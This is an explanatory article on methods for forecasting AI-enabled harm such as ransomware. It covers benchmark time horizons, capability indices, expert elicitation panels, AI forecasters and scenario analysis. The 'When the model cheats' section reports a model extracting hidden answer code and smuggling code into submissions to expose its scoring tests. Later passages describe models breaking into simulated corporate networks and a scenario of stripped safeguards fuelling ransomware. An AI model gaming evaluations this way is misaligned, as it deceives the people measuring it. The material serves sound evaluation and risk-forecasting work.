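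Barry also tried other curves. Models sometimes fail tasks that take a person only seconds, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now passed more tasks. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons.

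*Contamination* is another possible source of error. If test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, the model may reproduce a memorised solution instead of working it out. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. For most models, removing them changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects instead that the horizon drops because the model is especially good at making programs run better, which a handful of the long public tasks require. If he is right, a few tasks can change the result substantially.

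Most of these corrections lower the recent horizons and leave the older ones nearly unchanged, so they would also make the recent trend less steep. The corrected horizons mostly stay within METR's published intervals, but an interval can span a factor of eleven, so even a large correction can fall within it.

### When the model cheats

Cheating made the scoring unreliable in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it.

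METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would take eighteen months to grow that much, so the rule for scoring cheats affects the estimate as much as growth over the whole period the ransomware team is trying to forecast. Counting every cheat as a failure is probably too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without one. Counting cheats as successes is reasonable only if the forecaster cares about the ability to get around rules, as someone forecasting break-ins might.

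METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of its scores on other benchmarks and partly because of the long-term trend. Relying on the trend is sensible when judging one model, but a forecaster can't then use that model as new evidence for the trend.

Cheating also affects models whose results METR did publish. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and found that at least 16% of apparent successes were illegitimate.

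METR has since proposed the *expenditure horizon*, a measure that is not limited by the length of a longest task (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). It is the budget at which an AI system and human experts achieve the same improvement on a problem. Below that budget, AI achieves more for the same money. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, but six results are too few to establish a trend, and the human cost is a rough estimate.

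### Whether the test resembles the work

A model can also improve faster on the test than at the work the test is meant to represent, even without cheating or contamination. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for METR's tasks. Developers who train on large numbers of similar tasks will raise the horizon without seeing METR's own.

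There is some evidence that this happens. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training. METR's *Notes* also report that about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, would not satisfy the software's maintainers.

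In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that the time horizon badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Much of that gap may come from whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR's task lengths are based on people new to the project. If the company figures are based on its own researchers, who already know the code, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about two- to sevenfold. It is harder to explain Naam's other finding this way, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026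 than the extrapolations implied, because a fixed difference between insiders and outsiders would not affect the growth rate. Four months is a short period, but the slower growth is a serious concern for anyone who extends METR's trend to real work.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. This weakens any claim about what a 12-hour horizon means, but it affects the trend only if the bias differs between short and long tasks, which is possible given how few people attempted the long ones. He also stresses that the tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself has listed. None involve other agents, and very few have penalties for mistakes.

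These differences matter for ransomware, although hacking does resemble METR's tasks in that an intruder usually knows at once whether a password worked. But a real network may have defenders, and a clumsy intruder sets off alarms. The team should therefore expect the horizon to overstate success more against closely monitored firms than against unmonitored ones.

### Combining many benchmarks

Since any one benchmark saturates, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. The index relies on *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a similar index that Epoch AI built for mathematics, the chance that model i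 answers question j correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. A harder benchmark can therefore join the scale when an old one saturates, and the series doesn't have to start again.

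The score's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature gained only 6 points a year. At the faster rate, the top score would rise 21 points in eighteen months, slightly more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

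Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days, almost the same as METR's 129. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the rule comes from the models that METR measured.

Recent scores are above the trend line. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, so the trend would put the best model at about 168 in November. Globaia, which charts the index, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Some of the excess could come from recalculation, since Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can move old scores by a few points. But it could also reflect faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping to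 develop them.

Epoch AI has also tested which shape of curve predicts best. Because a flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, the group fitted eight shapes to only the early data and scored each on the later data, mainly over the following six months. Across the three measures that had sped up, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with one line for reasoning models and one for the others. METR's horizons were on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line there means steady doubling. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Since the data can't separate a straight line from a hyperbola, they don't justify much confidence in forecasts for 2028.

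The data can't show when growth will level off. METR doesn't fit a curve with a ceiling because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

### Extrapolating computing power

Before there were enough test results to extrapolate, forecasters extrapolated computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report estimating when someone could afford to train an AI system able to transform the world economy. Her method, known as *biological anchors*, based its estimates of the computation needed on biology, chiefly the human brain. She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and how much developers would spend. Her central estimate was about 2050.

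Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of METR's paper, connect this work to their own through what Cotra called the *effective horizon length*. Roughly, this is how long a model has to work before it finds out whether it did well. In simplified form,

training computation = computation per second × horizon in seconds × number of training examples.

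If the horizon is one second, training takes relatively little computation. If it is one year, the same formula requires about 32 million times as much. If affordable computation doubled every year, choosing one year instead of one second would move the forecast date 25 years later. Nobody in 2020 could measure the right value, so the forecast depended heavily on judgement.

METR's approach avoids this problem by measuring what models can do instead of what goes into them. But investment plans and chip production give forecasters who use Cotra's approach some warning of a change in computing power, while a trend in test results shows a change only after the models come out.

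### Sudden success on a smooth trend

A forecaster may extend the trend correctly and still be surprised by a particular attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke into a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, reports that both of these newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

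The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and had some extra starting access because of a setup error, which may explain part of the jump. Even so, going from no successes to only successes in under five months is far more abrupt than METR's curve suggests. With β at 0.6, the horizon must double more than ten times for the success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%, which would take nearly four years at METR's current rate.

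The two findings are compatible because METR's curve averages over many different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average can rise smoothly even when a new model succeeds at individual tasks that the previous one failed. Because a range is one task, or close to it, results on it can jump from one model to the next.

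A long attack can also go from usually failing to usually succeeding as reliability improves, because every step has to work. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. At 90% reliability per step, the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. At 98% it succeeds 55% of the time, and at 99.7% about 91%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how steady improvement can look like no progress followed by a breakthrough.

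For the ransomware team, a record of failed break-ins is therefore weak evidence that the next model will fail. The team would learn more from how many steps each attempt completed and where it stopped. If successive models get further before failing at the same obstacle, the team should put a substantial probability on a sudden change by June 2028, even if no model has yet got through.

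## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models for probabilities

No formula turns such test results into a probability, so the team has to ask experts how likely a sudden change is. It also needs their judgement on how many gangs will use AI for whole attacks, how often each gang will attack and how much a victim will lose. Most procedures for collecting such judgements descend from the *Delphi method*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see what the others answered and why. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

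### The IDEA protocol

IDEA is a two-round variant of Delphi that organisers can run by email. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, but the experts estimate both before and after the discussion.

The organisers start by recruiting a varied group. They don't simply look for the most eminent person, because years of experience, recommendations from peers and self-rated expertise don't predict who will do well on uncertain questions, as Hemming and Burgman (2018) report in *Who to Trust?*

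Each expert then investigates the question and settles what it means. Wording can greatly affect the answers. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with a fixed definition, framing the question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

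Next, each expert privately gives four numbers for each quantity:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- their confidence, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the two limits.

Suppose the team asks how many small firms a typical gang will attack in a year. One expert might give a lower limit of 5, an upper limit of 50, a best guess of 10, and 80% confidence that the true number is within those limits. Because the experts answer privately, they can't *anchor* on a colleague's number, which means starting from it and adjusting too little. Giving the limits first keeps them from anchoring on their own best guess and drawing a narrow range around it. People asked for a 90% range tend to be overconfident and make it too narrow. They do better when they choose a range and then say how sure they are of it, so the team asks for confidence last.

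A facilitator then shows everyone the results and leads a discussion. People tend to judge by the examples that come to mind most easily, and to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Hearing other people's evidence helps counter both tendencies. The discussion also reveals when two experts have understood the question differently. The experts then make a second private estimate, so nobody has to defer to a senior colleague or go along with the group. The organisers combine the answers with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

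In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method on 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups. The participants forecast 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The groups' pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence for the procedure, but monitoring programmes regularly measured these quantities. Experts on AI misuse can seldom check their estimates against measurements, so they have had less chance to learn from their mistakes.

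### SaferAI's panel and its simulated experts

SaferAI used IDEA for its model of ransomware attacks on small firms, the same crime the team has to forecast. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine gave estimates before and after an online workshop facilitated by *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

The experts had to estimate how each part of the attack would change if AI could solve a given benchmark task. Ten parts and five levels of difficulty make 50 estimates of four numbers each, or 200 numbers per round. To reduce the work, SaferAI left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

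SaferAI could not measure the experts' calibration because nobody knows the right answers. Instead, it checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. If everyone has the same information, an expert who disagrees with eight colleagues has some reason to be less certain. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their ranges ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation means that one expert's narrow range may not reflect the same degree of knowledge as another's. It doesn't prove that the expert is wrong, since they may know something that the others don't.

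The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some answers appeared to be mistakes, such as one expert's figure that was a third of the value without AI, and another's identical answers for every level of difficulty.

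Jackson and colleagues note that few specialists know both their own field and AI, and nine people could not have covered all nine of SaferAI's risk models. SaferAI therefore also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when a risk model multiplies its parts together, and the human estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

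The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, as expected when one model simulates all five, so their agreement shouldn't increase confidence in the estimates. They were less consistent in other ways, sometimes giving a lower estimate for an AI system that could solve harder tasks.

*Scalable Delphi* proposes broader checks, including whether AI estimates respond to relevant evidence and predict benchmark results that researchers can verify. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop found it promising that AI estimates correlate highly with human ones in recent work. But correlation can't reveal an error of scale, since it would be perfect even if every simulated estimate were exactly 70% too low. For the ransomware team, simulated experts are a reasonable way to estimate the success rates of individual steps, but people should estimate the number of attacks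 and the losses.

### Forecasts of catastrophic risk

Structured discussion does not always reduce disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages between June and October. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The two groups still disagreed about AI at the end. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%.

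The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work on their disagreement. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 160 even though the groups had heard each other's arguments. Track records don't settle the matter either, since the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions.

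People have more information to draw on when a question is narrower and its date is nearer. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, deliberately or by accident, with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and rose to 1.5% assuming AI had reached several stated capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

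The experts also considered what would happen if AI helped 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, their estimate of the risk fell back close to the baseline when they assumed both that AI models had safeguards and that suppliers of synthetic DNA screened customers and orders. A government could use this as a reason to require both measures, but it isn't evidence that they work, because the estimate depends on the experts' beliefs about how effective the measures would be.

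Conditional forecasts like these allow a useful check. If one person gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reaches the stated capabilities, that person can't think AI has more than a 20% chance of reaching them, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Someone who thinks the capabilities are likely, or who learns that AI already has them, must raise the overall figure. (Medians from a group don't have to obey this rule exactly, since different people can supply each median.)

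A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of cause and effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that is more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad. A forecaster should expect a weak economy if that party wins, even if its policies do no harm. Similarly, if AI matches top virologists, AI is probably more capable in general, so other capabilities may account for part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

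The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, repeatedly surveys the same group of experts. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The last two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and assume slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

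| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. The experts thought a smaller disaster much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

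LEAP also has a forecast closer to the ransomware team's question. The median expert expected online crime losses reported to the FBI to reach $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. Those figures are 1.7 and 2.4 times the 2025 total. The team could use them as a rough check on its own growth rate, but ransomware is a tiny part of the FBI's total, and many experts were thinking mainly of fraud.

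A median forecast hides both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that each accounts for about half of the variation across LEAP's questions. A decision-maker who relies on one typical expert's range will therefore miss about half of the variation.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that the state of AI in 2030 best matched the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. In its report, the institute first described this figure, incorrectly, as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

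### Risk forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one per model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Every week each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of the four.

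The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with LEAP's. The models put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The experts put it at 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the same dates.

For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two estimates must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is the exception. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent people, because all four models come from two companies and can read the same articles, including the institute's own expert forecasts.

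The models' estimates place most of the risk after the first twelve months. They give a probability of 0.01% for those months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, which implies about 0.14% a year for the remaining period. The forecast therefore depends on a large change in the world, and records from the past few years cannot confirm or refute it.

The institute's main reason for trusting the models is their record on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Half of the questions are about data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, did worse than the superforecasters,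 but a system exactly as accurate as they are would do at least as badly 41% of the time by chance.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

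Forecasters on ForecastBench usually see the current market price, which is a more serious problem for long-range forecasts. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had been given, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of entries tested. Submitting the price unchanged would score about 71. The institute's own basic AI models scored 68 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would get by answering 50% every time. The best systems can search for information and probably need the price less. But there is no reliable market price for a catastrophe in 2050, so a model forecasting one would lack the information that helps most on the test.

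ForecastBench also can't detect the kind of error that matters here. It uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the error worsens the average score by (q − p)². Saying 6% when the truth is 2% worsens it by only 0.0016. In Dominus's figures, Cassi's system and the superforecasters are 0.0047 apart on market questions, about three times as much. Even that gap is well within the margin of error, so a forecaster could overstate the probability of every rare danger threefold and still match the superforecasters.

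AI models may also lose some of their advantage on long questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, attributes their success largely to speed, because a model can look up historical base rates for almost every part of a question in half an hour. An AI-caused catastrophe has no historical base rate. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that specialists still rated the models below top superforecasters.

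Even if the models fully matched superforecasters, that would only partly recommend their forecasts of AI risk. The risk depends heavily on how fast AI improves, and Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts did. ForecastBench is therefore fairly good evidence for AI forecasts for the next few months, but very weak evidence for AIRO's 6% for 2050. It also can't show that the experts' 2% is better.

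*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that such numbers make guesses look like the output of a tested method. It adds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a bare probability can't provide one. This is a strong objection to basing a law on an estimate of 2% or 6%, but a weaker one to using the forecasts to find out what people disagree about or which developments would change their minds. One of the essay's authors advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

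### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a certain attack by June 2028 at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The team could combine these using the mean (3.7%), the median (1%) or the *geometric mean of odds*. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the three experts' odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. The cube root of their product is about 0.0104, which converts back to a probability of about 1.03%.

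The table shows how each result changes if one expert becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.7% | 3.7% | 17% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.03% | 0.10% | 2.1% |

The mean is right if one of the three experts has the correct probability and the team has no idea which. It also suits decisions about money. If the attack would cost an insurer $100 million, the expected loss under that assumption is $3.7 million, and a premium based on the median would cover just over a quarter of that loss. However, the highest answer accounts for nine-tenths of the mean, so one careless or alarmist expert can largely determine the estimate.

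The median protects against slips like the ones on SaferAI's panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses it for its headline figures. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it. When a few people give much higher probabilities than the rest, as often happens with catastrophic risks, the mean can be several times the median. A reader who sees only LEAP's 2% can't tell whether a few people gave much higher probabilities.

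The geometric mean of odds uses every answer and treats a tenfold disagreement in either direction about equally. It also gives the same result whether the team pools the answers before or after updating on new evidence. If a discovery multiplies each expert's odds by five, it multiplies the pooled odds by five as well. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 13.7% and pooling first gives 16.1%. The order doesn't affect the median either when the number of experts is odd. But a single answer near zero can drag the geometric mean down, and an answer of exactly zero makes it zero.

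Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, uses a geometric mean to combine estimates in its work on possible precursors of existential risk. Three members put the probability of an accidental biological or chemical disaster at 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and the group reported 2.6%. The arithmetic mean would have been 4.3%.

The team could also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in which this weighting improved group judgements. For AI misuse, though, the test questions would have to cover the near future or the recent past, and skill at answering them may not carry over to forecasts for 2028.

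The mean of the experts' probabilities is the best default for estimating an insurer's expected loss, provided the experts have first had a chance to correct their mistakes. The team should publish the individual answers too, since a mean of 3.7% could also come from three experts who all gave that answer.

When a model has several parts, averaging experts' estimates for each part separately can distort the total. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attacks that cost $10,000 each, and another expects 10 attacks that cost $1 million each. Both forecast a total loss of $10 million, but averaging the number of attacks and the cost separately gives 505 attacks at $505,000 each, or about $255 million. SaferAI avoids this by running its model many times, taking every number in a run from one randomly chosen expert, and then combining the totals.

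## Building a set of scenarios

However a team combines its experts' answers, the result covers only the questions it thought to ask. Scenario builders begin a step earlier, by working out which futures are worth asking about. The usual procedure runs as follows:

1. Fix the decision and the date.
2. List the forces that could change the outcome.
3. Keep the forces that are both important and uncertain.
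4. Give each one a few possible values and combine them.
5. Discard the combinations that don't make sense.
6. Write a story for each combination that remains.
7. Name early signs that would show which story is coming true.

Suppose the ransomware team works for an insurer that has to decide whether small firms must keep offline backups, which attackers can't reach, to qualify for cover in June 2028. The team's list of forces might include the skill of the best AI models, the price of running them, police pressure on gangs and laws against paying ransoms. Some important forces are easy to predict. AI will almost certainly be better at hacking in 2028 than it is now, so every story includes that improvement.

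The team might keep three forces: whether criminals can download models nearly as capable as the best, whether safeguards hold on models that developers host, and whether small firms adopt AI-based defences. If each has two possible values, there are eight combinations. But criminals who can download a near-best model have little need to get past the safeguards on hosted ones, so the four combinations with downloads reduce to two. That leaves six, and the team might write up three or four of them.

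In the scenarios with downloadable models, early signs would include a shrinking gap between those models and the best ones on hacking tests, and someone publishing a version without safeguards within days of a model's release. The team should write these signs down in advance, because people are good at explaining surprises away. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how far experts changed their minds when events went against their predictions. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, reports that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% as far as their own earlier probabilities required, compared with 19% for "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists excuses such as bad luck, a close call and being right except about the timing.

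### Why most combinations have to go

Ten variables with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Reading one combination a minute without a break would take more than 18 years.

Many planners avoid the problem by choosing only two uncertainties and drawing them as crossed axes, which gives four scenarios. This is quick but leaves out every other uncertainty on the list. *Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, keeps all the variables and checks their values two at a time. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the analyst makes 1,125 judgements instead of nearly ten million. Each pair of values that can't occur together rules out 390,625 combinations.

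The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used this method for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, which it published in July 2025. Its staff began with 25 variables and kept nine that mattered for policy and were as independent of each other as possible. They dropped causes that lay further back, such as a global recession, and effects that came later, such as job losses. Each of the nine became a yes/no question:

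- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Are guardrails good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to keep AI systems to their developers' goals once people can no longer check the work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
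- Can the public download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects, for instance of over $10 billion, to beat each other to a decisive advantage?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI?

Nine yes/no questions give 512 combinations. CFG checked pairs and triplets of answers and discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Only inconsistency makes a future impossible. An implausible future can still happen, and an irrelevant one may even be likely.

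Ruling out a single pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, so each rule deserves a close look. One of CFG's rules excludes an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can automate AI research. CFG assumes governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as a security priority. This is doubtful because governments often spend money on what they expect a technology to do, and both countries could start $10 billion projects based only on what they hope AI will do.

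Another rule matters more for the ransomware team. CFG left out futures in which the public can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because misuse is more relevant to policy. It states that the excluded futures are not unlikely. (As printed, the rule would instead remove futures in which guardrails fail, which is presumably a mistake.) If powerful downloadable models lead to misuse throughout the finished set, this results from the selection and is not evidence that they would do so in reality.

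CFG grouped the surviving combinations into about ten stories and revised them with 20 outside experts, none of them directly affiliated with the industry. In the early drafts, an arms race always led to acute conflict. Some of the experts thought a long, measured rivalry was also plausible, so CFG wrote both endings.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. In Big AI, a few companies control capable agents. The other three are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

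One ending of Plateau, called Decentralised mayhem, is close to the ransomware team's question. In late 2027 an American company releases a downloadable model with tamper-resistant guardrails. A research collective breaks them in December, and uncensored versions spread online. In early 2028 ransomware overwhelms retailers and town governments, and smaller companies suffer most. By mid-2028, AI companies are selling defensive models that small firms resent having to buy.

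In CFG's scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising then. The attack it describes is possible without a plateau, because it requires only a strong downloadable model, someone who removes its safeguards, and firms that are slow to react. The team can reuse that chain of events and leave out the rest of the scenario.

CFG also attached numbers to its stories. For example, computing power grows 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times a year in Take-off, before growth gradually slows. CFG chose these numbers to fit the stories, so they help readers compare the scenarios but don't make any of them more credible.

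CFG gives three reasons why history is of limited use here: AI capabilities are advancing at an unprecedented rate, AI may speed up its own development, and the politics around it are unsettled. These are good reasons not to base a forecast on a single precedent, but weaker reasons to ignore precedents altogether. CFG itself uses one when it compares its imagined slump in AI investment to the dot-com bust.

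The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws more on history in its set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) compares accelerating AI progress to DNA sequencing, where new methods made costs fall faster and faster between 2000 and 2020. The comparison shows that a technology can accelerate for two decades, but not how likely AI is to do the same.

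### Scenarios for governments

Hobbs and colleagues mainly vary whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates up to 2030. They give evidence for and against each possibility and also extrapolate trends. If progress continues, AI systems in mid-2030 can complete software tasks that take a person 24 days. That estimate uses METR's older doubling time of seven months. With the newer doubling time of four months, AI would reach that level around the start of 2028. A scenario meant to represent steady progress could therefore come true more than two years early, so users of any set of scenarios should check the cutoff date for its evidence, which was October 2025 for this set.

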